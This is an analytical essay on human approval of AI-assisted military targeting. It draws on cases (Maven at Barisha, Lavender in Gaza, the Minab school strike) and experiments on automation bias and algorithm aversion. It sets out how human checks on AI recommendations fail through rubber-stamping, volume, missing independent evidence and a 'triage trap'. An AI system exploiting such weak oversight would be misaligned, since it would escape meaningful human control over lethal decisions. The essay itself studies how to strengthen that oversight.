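A single attack can show more about the software than these totals, if someone discloses the software's role in it. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press.

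Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven's software detected the friends' vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle and killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

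If this account is right, the software worked as its designers intended and detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. Like the tips that sent a camera after the wrong car in Mosul, the detection directed people's attention to something, and they inferred its meaning from the situation. During a raid on one of the world's most wanted men, any nearby vehicle could look like a rescue party or an escape.

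In Somalia, detecting someone in the bushes was a success because that person might have been about to shoot. The commander at Barisha received the same kind of information, and it mattered whether he learned anything else before he gave the order. The published account, which relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, does not establish how long he had, whether he looked at the video himself or what the software displayed. It therefore cannot show whether he judged the vehicle hostile or only confirmed that it was there.

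### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Some systems propose people as targets instead of marking objects. Israel used one called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. This task is closer to the NSA's SKYNET experiment than to Maven's computer vision. Officers approved each recommendation in about 20 seconds, according to the first press reports, which relied on anonymous Israeli sources.

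The Israeli military disputed that description. Kahn and colleagues also consider it "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think the results reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required under their own rules. They make this judgement in one footnote of a paper on another subject, so it is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but not a full rebuttal. The military has an obvious interest in denying the story, and outsiders cannot question the anonymous sources behind it.

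The number of seconds an officer spends reviewing each name may matter less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a system scores a large population and lists everyone above a passing score. A strict passing score produces a list of 600 people, 30 of them civilians, while a looser one produces a list of 1,000, 200 of them civilians. A commander who chooses the looser score accepts 170 more civilians on the list before any officer sees a name.

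An officer can then remove those civilians only by using information that the score does not already include, such as a recent interview or a recording of the person's voice. Without such information, an officer who spent 20 minutes on the file would mostly be rereading what the software had used. A short check that drew on new information might catch some errors, though 20 seconds would rarely be enough to examine a case for killing someone. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did make a real decision, but it was about what error rate to accept rather than about the person on the screen.

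### Minab, February 2026

People can also prepare a disastrous target list without much help from AI. On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

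Many people immediately blamed AI because the military had used it widely in the campaign. Former officials and others familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that the error was human. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. Central Command keeps a list of such sites that analysts have built up over decades, and they had apparently failed to record the change. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and satellite images showed the new wall and a separate entrance. Albergotti's sources spoke within weeks of the strike, and most were anonymous, so their explanation is provisional.

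Minab was a planned attack on a fixed site, so the reviewers were less rushed than a drone crew following a car. People would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, which might well have exposed the mistake. But a reviewer who trusted the old entry had little reason to request the comparison, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

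## Experiments on checklists, machine advice and overruling

Approvers must decide how far to trust a target that software proposes, much as reviewers had to decide how far to trust the old entry for the school in Minab. They can err through automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

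People can die when operators follow wrong machine advice or overrule correct advice. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Writers on law and ethics have mostly worried about automation bias, and often assume it occurs. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that repetition is turning this assumption into conventional wisdom without evidence from war. Several experiments have now tested it, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

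### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues told participants to imagine that they were directing an armed drone. They showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

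The robot introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of who was right.

The first experiment had 135 student participants. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but only 53.8 per cent of their answers were right after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen.

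The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced an even higher reversal rate of 67.3 per cent. Accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, worse than guessing. One version of the robot had a human face and argued with participants, with lines such as "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" Another was a plain machine that answered in a text box. Participants still reversed themselves 65.1 per cent of the time when the plain machine disagreed, so a human manner made little difference.

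A robot that disagrees at random provides no information. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time is still right 72 per cent of the time when the robot disagrees, and the robot is right in the other 28 per cent, so participants would have done best to ignore it.

But they did not know that the advice was random, and the researchers never told them which answers had been correct. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose a participant is right 65 per cent of the time, believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of two things has happened:

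*participant wrong, robot right: 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28*

*participant right, robot wrong: 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13*

Given those beliefs, the robot is right about 68 per cent of the time (0.28 ÷ 0.41), and changing the answer is sensible. The participants' mistake was believing that an untested machine was good at the task. Commanders could make the same mistake if nobody tells them how often their software is wrong.

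When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was as random as the disagreement. An approver who already thinks a man is hostile could gain the same false confidence from software that happens to agree. In practice, this effect would be harder to notice than the effect of disagreement.

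Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm someone than by bad advice to hold back. But the participants knew that nobody would die, so this may not hold in real strikes.

The researchers stress that their task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether participants would have deferred as readily to a confident colleague. The symbols had disappeared by the time the robot gave its opinion, so participants could compare its advice only with an uncertain memory. Many of the reversals therefore do not fit a strict definition of automation bias, which requires available evidence that the machine is wrong.

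### West Point cadets and a guide to aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets could work out the answer themselves by using a guide to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. These civilians had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

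Everyone had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After their first answer, most received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

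In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time (20 of 516 rounds). Civilians did so 9.0 per cent of the time (143 of 1,592). These figures understate the danger of wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. If half of the rounds had wrong advice, the rates in those rounds were:

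*cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 7.8 per cent*

*civilians: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18.0 per cent*

The paper also gives higher figures of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex.

Even the higher figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because the denominator includes cases where the participant's first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the later rounds, cadets with the right answer abandoned it about one time in ten when the AI disagreed (7.8 ÷ 0.77), and civilians about one time in three (18.0 ÷ 0.52). These are rough estimates, because the later rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft.

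The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two possible answers. Although they had the guide, many of them evidently could not use it or did not try.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The counts do not support that conclusion well. If the advice was correct in half of the rounds, cadets "rejected" it in nearly nine out of ten of them, although they had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds without advice. Most of these rejections therefore seem to come from people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

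The difference in automation bias between the two groups is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may have helped. The cadets also all attended an American academy, took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, earned a small course bonus for completing it, and were much better at the task. The statistical model found no clear link between a person's practice score and following wrong advice, which is evidence against skill as the explanation. But weaker participants started with fewer right answers to abandon, which could have hidden a link.

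Across all the rounds with advice, cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5 per cent of the time) as after human advice (6.1 per cent), and the gap could easily be chance. They responded more to what the researchers told them about the adviser's training. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a contractor's or commander's assurance that a system has passed its tests could influence approvers more than anything on the screen.

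A good test record can also make errors harder to catch, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review the paper cites, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the experiments described here, half of the advice was wrong or random, so a cadet in the ninth round may have been more alert than an approver whose software has been right for the past month.

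### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers tested something closer to the computer vision in Project Maven. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed video clips to 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner's orders allowed firing only after positive identification of hostile intent.

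The 12 clips lasted about 20 seconds each. In one set, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-detection software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The trainees clicked to shoot or let the clip run to the end.

Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes, and suggest this was partly because they had been warned in the briefing that labels might be wrong. A warning alone cannot be the whole explanation, since people in the American experiments followed the robot even though it also said it could be wrong.

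Relying on their own eyes did not always serve the trainees well. For the clearer version of the cabin scene, the published model gives a baseline of 0.84 and an effect of 1.72 for the object in the person's hands. If these are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, they imply the following rates of correct decisions:

*rifle: 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, or about 93 per cent*

*camera: 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or about 29 per cent*

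On that reading, the trainees usually shot the person with the camera. They had heard in the briefing that the area was hostile, so they may have been expecting a gun. A correct label on the camera could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the researchers found no sign that it did. The result therefore gives little support to the hope that software will correct people's false expectations, as supporters of such software suggest it might have done in Kabul.

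With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The estimates for the labels are imprecise, and some point in opposite directions in different scenes. The trainees were also looking for one person in a short clip, whereas software is likely to be most useful when there is too much video for anyone to watch.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is by far the largest military study. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

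Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be hurt, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

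This result is important evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. The participants belonged to a military that has used such systems in war, and the sample was large enough to make a chance result less likely. But as Shereshevsky describes it, the study compares how often people approved strikes and doesn't measure whether they approved the right ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that participants approve 90 per cent of strikes proposed by human officers and 80 per cent of identical strikes proposed by software. They trust the software less, but if half of its proposals were bad, they would still approve most of the bad ones. They might be right to trust the software less, or they might trust the human officers too much. Calling the gap "aversion", if that means an error, assumes that the software deserved as much trust as the officers.

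The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations of the software's advice led to "more thoughtful evaluations". That would be a benefit if the details helped people reject bad targets as well as accept good ones. But a wrong recommendation can also be detailed. The file on Zemari Ahmadi would have contained a full day of apparently suspicious stops. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

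These results do not disprove the press reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's recommendations in about 20 seconds. Participants who know that researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than an officer working through a long list during a war. But because the reports are disputed, they cannot show that the participants behaved unnaturally.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that people defer to a machine when they have no good way to check it, and otherwise trust their own judgement. The table shows what each group could check.

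| Study | Participants | Source of advice | What they could check it against | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Robot giving random answers | A brief memory of a symbol | Reversed 58 to 67 per cent of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | AI or human analyst, right or wrong at random | Three aircraft features and a guide | Followed wrong AI advice in about 8 per cent (cadets) and 18 per cent (civilians) of the rounds that had it |
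| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Right or wrong labels on video | The video itself | Showed no measurable response to the labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Replica of an AI system, compared with human analysts | Information about the proposed strike, with more detail in one experiment | Approved fewer strikes when the AI proposed them |

The first three rows fit this explanation. People followed the machine most when they had only a faint memory to check it against, and least when the object was on the screen. The answers within the robot experiments also fit. Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. Participants were also less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so even a weak memory offered some protection.

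The fit is weaker than it appears. The reversal rates in the first row cover every disagreement, whereas those in the second include people who had no right answer to abandon. On the rough estimate above, civilians with the aircraft guide gave up a right answer about a third of the time, so the two studies differ less than the table suggests. The guide may also have helped less than it seems. The example advice screen in the paper's appendix shows the adviser's answer and the participant's own, but no aircraft, so participants may have had to decide from memory whether to switch.

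The Israeli study fits least well, because its participants trusted the machine less than a human even though they could not go and look at the target. Perhaps people fall back on a general suspicion of machines when they can't check the facts and the consequences are grave. If so, the students should also have been suspicious, since they thought the robot was advising them on whether to kill people. But the students were civilians looking at symbols, while the Israeli participants knew what a strike was and may have read about the failures of such systems. The studies differ in participants' military experience, the realism of the task and the ability to check the facts, so comparing them cannot show which matters most.

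An experiment could separate these causes by giving officers the same advice and changing only what they can check. Half would keep the video on the screen while they considered the advice, and half would see only a written summary. Kahn and colleagues already have part of this comparison, because some of their harder rounds hid one feature of the aircraft completely. They left those rounds out of their analysis of errors because participants could not verify the answer, but if this explanation is right, participants should have deferred more in those rounds.

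If the explanation is right, an approver's position in the chain matters a great deal. A commander who watches the raw video is roughly in the position of the Australian trainees. A senior official with a one-page profile is closer to the students with the robot. That official sees someone's conclusion without the evidence behind it, so more training in how AI works would not give the official anything to check.

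Asking people to commit to an answer first may not be enough either. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already recorded an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Time to deliberate would presumably help more if people could use it to look at the evidence again.

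### What surgical checklists suggest

Checklists are supposed to ensure that people look again. The best evidence on whether they do comes from surgery, where mistakes about identity also have grave results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires a team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm aloud who the patient is, which operation they are doing and where on the body.

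Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared results at eight hospitals in eight cities before and after they introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. These were large improvements for a cheap measure. But the study had no control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes could have contributed. The staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

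Ontario then provided a much larger test, after the province told its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes could have been due to chance.

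The hospitals reported that their staff almost always completed the checklist. Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and expert on patient safety, argued in a commentary on the study that the likely reason for the disappointing result was that many teams had not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is out of the room. The result may also have been disappointing because Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, or because three months was too short for teams to change their habits.

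Later research gives some support to Leape's view. In a large Dutch hospital, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that deaths were much less common when staff had completed the whole checklist, while a partly completed one seemed no better than none. That comparison may overstate the checklist's benefit, because a team has more time to finish it in calm, planned surgery than in an emergency. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but could not remove them all. Bergs and colleagues (2014) combined seven studies and found fewer complications and deaths after hospitals introduced the checklist. The benefit was closely linked to how well staff carried out the prescribed care.

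A checklist can help when people carry out the checks, but completed forms are poor evidence that they did. This probably applies to strikes too, although surgical studies can't prove it. A strike cell can tick the box for a second source when that source only repeats the first, or tick "no civilians present" without asking anyone to search the imagery for them.

The comparison is also limited because verifying a target is harder than verifying a patient. A surgical team can read the patient's wristband and often ask the patient, and it usually finds out within days if it has made a serious mistake. The people who approve strikes have to judge a stranger's status from a distance, and investigators rarely visit the site afterwards. If Ontario's hospitals could not easily tell whether staff had done a check or only ticked the box, a military command with much weaker feedback will find it harder.

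### Refusals that nobody has counted

None of these experiments took place during a real strike, and no published study appears to have measured how often approvers refuse one. The evidence on refusals is limited to individual cases. Some pilots refused to drop bombs for Talon Anvil, and higher command turned down the first request to attack the World Central Kitchen cars at the warehouse. Nobody outside the armed forces knows what share of requests were refused, or whether that share has changed since software began proposing targets.

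A refusal rate would be informative but hard to interpret. If a commander approves 98 of 100 proposals, the staff may have removed the weak ones beforehand, or the commander may approve almost anything. Official records also miss many refusals, because analysts often drop a proposal before submitting it if they sense that the commander has doubts.

The number of proposals matters as much as the approval rate. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders were so wary of the machine that they approved only 60 per cent of its proposals, compared with 90 per cent of the human analysts' proposals, they would still approve 10,950 strikes a year instead of 90. Algorithm aversion, even if it is real and strong, would not prevent a huge increase in the number of people killed by mistake unless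 the machine's proposals were far more accurate than the analysts'.

To test whether approvers can tell good proposals from bad ones, researchers need cases that they know should have been rejected. Armed forces have such cases, along with the video, chat logs and intelligence that the strike cell had at the time. They could give experienced commanders a mixture of sound strikes and strikes that killed the wrong people, without revealing the outcomes, and count how many of each the commanders approve.

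## When an approval counts as a human decision

No law or treaty requires armed forces to test their approvers this way. Official texts describe the human role in a strike in broad terms, and most cover weapons that choose their own targets, not software that advises a person.

### What official texts ask of a person

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on remotely operated aircraft. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon or operates it must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But Klare (2023),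 in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new edition seemed designed to make it easier to bring such weapons into the American arsenal.

The directive does not explain what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012. American diplomats had defended the vagueness at UN talks in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and that a commander can exercise judgement in deciding when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. That makes sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether two minutes with a summary is enough to approve a drone strike.

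In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the 2023 directive within 90 days of 5 June, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new edition appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their workings and results and can correct them. But its public text has no rule about what a person must examine before approving a strike. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days.

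The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it pledge to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and it does not specify how much time or evidence those people should have.

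Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restrict the rest. It has also argued that advisory software should support human judgement without displacing it. Its 1987 commentary on the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions predates such software but gives more practical guidance. According to the commentary, people who plan an attack have to rely on information from others, but they must ask for more if they have even slight doubt, and must seriously check the accuracy of what they receive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and the commentary is not law, but few other authoritative texts describe so clearly what an approver should do.

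States have negotiated in Geneva over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate that ran until a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Their 2025 draft described a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. It also referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves open much the same question as the American wording. The talks require consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly separately asked governments for their views on other military uses of AI, including decision support, but that discussion is at a much earlier stage.

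### Software that only advises

Under the American directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, 2023). A drone that fires at a car its crew has chosen is at most semi-autonomous. The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser, so it may not cover the missile itself.

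Software that suggests the car to the crew is not a weapon in either sense. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific protocols for testing it. This is slightly overstated, because weapon systems that contain AI must comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But those principles are general, and a weapons policy is still hard to apply to a program that only passes names or coordinates to a person.

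*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a broader definition. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the rule should cover the software that commands drones and munitions, because targets are increasingly selected there. They want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, so they are not trying to slow such software down. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

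Even the definition CSIS proposes would apply only to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An officer who presses "Accept" on every proposal intervenes every time, so a rule using that definition would not cover the software, however little the officer examined each proposal. A military could therefore avoid the rule by requiring someone to press a button before each strike.

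A dispute in early 2026 also left open how much a human approver has to do. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Those safeguards concerned weapons without a human approver, but the company's model was already summarising documents in the Maven Smart System for people who approved targets.

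The Pentagon has begun to plan for a smaller human role. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

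An officer who has to start each action can hold up a strike by hesitating, but if the officer only monitors, the strike goes ahead unless the officer intervenes in time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that neither arrangement guarantees the ability to intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be too slow or may trust it too much.

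### Five conditions for a decision

An approval is a human decision if the approver's own examination could have changed the result. Outsiders can check whether the circumstances allowed a different result, even though they can't observe the approver's thinking.

The approver needs some evidence that does not come from the recommendation. If software has marked a car on a video, the unmarked video may be enough. If it has scored a man from his phone records, a paragraph explaining the score is not independent evidence, but an interview with someone who knows him might be. An investigator could test this by taking the recommendation and everything derived from it out of the file, then asking whether the rest is enough to judge the target.

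The approver also needs time to examine that evidence. Suppose an officer receives 50 proposals in a 12-hour shift and needs half an hour to examine each file properly:

*time available = 720 minutes ÷ 50 = 14.4 minutes for each proposal*

*proposals the officer can examine properly = 720 ÷ 30 = 24*

The officer must either leave the other 26 undecided or approve them without examining them properly. Wood and Rebera usefully treat judgement as a finite resource. A unit could save the officer's attention for the doubtful cases, but someone or something would first have to decide which cases were doubtful.

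The third condition is competence. An approver must know what the sensors cannot show and how often the software is wrong in similar terrain and weather. A general may be an excellent judge of tactics but be unable to tell a rifle from a shovel on thermal video. Testing approvers on past strikes could measure their competence.

The fourth condition is the power to refuse without penalty. It is easy to establish from the rules whether officers have formal authority to refuse, but harder to find out what happened to those who used it. An investigator would need to know whether officers who refused strikes kept their posts and were promoted as often as others, and whether they had to justify themselves more than officers who approved.

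Finally, the approver must refuse some proposals, and they must be the right ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are wrong and the approver refuses 10. At that same refusal rate, an approver who picked at random would stop one wrong strike on average, while one who had examined the files well might stop seven.

### Three approvers

Approvers at different points in the chain meet these conditions to different degrees. The table describes typical cases, and an individual approver may do better or worse.

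| Condition | White House reviewer with a summary | Strike commander with live video | Operator confirming a software proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Little, unless the reviewer asks for the original reports | The video, usually with analysts' descriptions attached | The image, if a mistake would show in it |
| Time | Usually days or weeks | Minutes or hours | Depends on the number of proposals |
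| Competence | Strong on policy, often weak on imagery | Strong on tactics, mixed on imagery | Depends on training and knowledge of the error rate |
| Power to refuse | High | High on paper, lower when an attack seems close | Depends on rank and the unit's habits |
| Refusals | Known from a few accounts | Known from individual cases | No published count |

The White House reviewer's approval seems hard to count as a human decision, but that depends on which question the reviewer was answering. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence. Its example is an enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths but is also in secret ceasefire talks. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the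 talks.

A White House official may refuse a strike because of negotiations that nobody in the strike cell knows about. But the same official cannot tell from a one-page profile whether the man on the screen is the commander. The official's signature can therefore be a real decision about policy while only ratifying the identification. This becomes a problem when people further down the chain take the signature as confirmation of the identification too.

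Looking at the man on the screen may not help a strike commander catch a mistaken identification. The commander in charge of the Kabul strike had a team watching for eight hours, but this did little good because everyone was looking for a bomber. Refusing a strike can also leave the identification unchecked. Higher command turned down the first request to attack the World Central Kitchen cars because the aid lorries were too close, which left in place the assumption that the gunmen belonged to Hamas.

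Whether an operator's approval of a software proposal counts as a decision depends mainly on what kind of mistake the software makes. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person reviews the footage, sees no weapon and stops the process. That check works because the footage is independent of the flag and shows the mistake. If the system flagged the same man because of his phone calls, footage of him unarmed would not contradict the flag, since members of armed groups are often unarmed. An operator who could make a decision in the first case could only ratify the flag in the second, even with the same training and time.

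### Do procedures restrain force or spread the blame?

Defenders of layered approval argue that anyone who wants to use force should have to persuade someone else. Some weak proposals then never reach an approver, because staff do not want to defend them. Written reasons also help investigators. The commentary in War on the Rocks notes that investigators reviewing the Kabul strike could reconstruct what analysts had seen and what they had assumed. Armed forces can learn from such a reconstruction.

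Critics reply that a long chain of approvals allows each person to assume that someone else has checked. Suppose three reviewers can each catch half of all wrong identifications. If they examine the evidence separately, one error in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second and third trust the first instead of checking, half get through, even though all three reviewers have signed.

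Several scholars have developed parts of this criticism. In 2013, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro described drone crews' work as "bureaucratized killing", divided into tasks that an organisation can monitor and manage like other labour. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argued in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that systematic killing wears away moral restraint in those who do it, because they come to treat people as objects to process. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman distinguished a missile's ability to reliably hit the point its crew aims at from evidence that the person standing there is a lawful target. Advocates of precise weapons tend to conflate the two.

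These criticisms are most persuasive where reviewers all work from the same description, as they did in Uruzgan, and less so where a reviewer knows something new, like the official who knows about the ceasefire talks. An extra approver helps if they bring different evidence or ask a different question. Otherwise the extra approval may do harm, because it makes everyone else more confident.

The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that decision-support software can affect every stage of targeting, so that the person approving a strike chooses among options the software has already shaped. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode, who studies international norms, and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had left operators with seconds to act and a poor understanding of the machine, and that armed forces had gradually come to accept this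 as normal.

The commentary in War on the Rocks calls the narrowing of options a "triage trap". An approver who sees ten proposals can refuse all ten, but cannot weigh a report that the software ranked too low to display. None of the five conditions fully deals with this, because even an approver who refuses often still chooses from the software's list.

Human staff also narrow the options, as they did when they condensed a file into a "baseball card" for the president. But a president can ask the person who wrote the card why it omits a report. Wood and Rebera explain that with a large machine-learning system, even the developers may be unable to trace how an input led to an output. They propose training people with good character and practical judgement, because no rulebook can list everything that matters in a strike. This is a reasonable aim, but a commander with both qualities could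 still kill the wrong people if given a false description.

Albergotti argues that people are the larger danger. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though a single crash can end a company's programme. He is right that software should be compared with the people it would assist or replace, who failed to notice the school in Minab. But car companies can count miles and crashes, while armed forces often don't find out whom they have killed. Nobody can yet show that targeting software makes fewer mistakes overall, and Albergotti accepts that it could make deadly errors on a larger scale.

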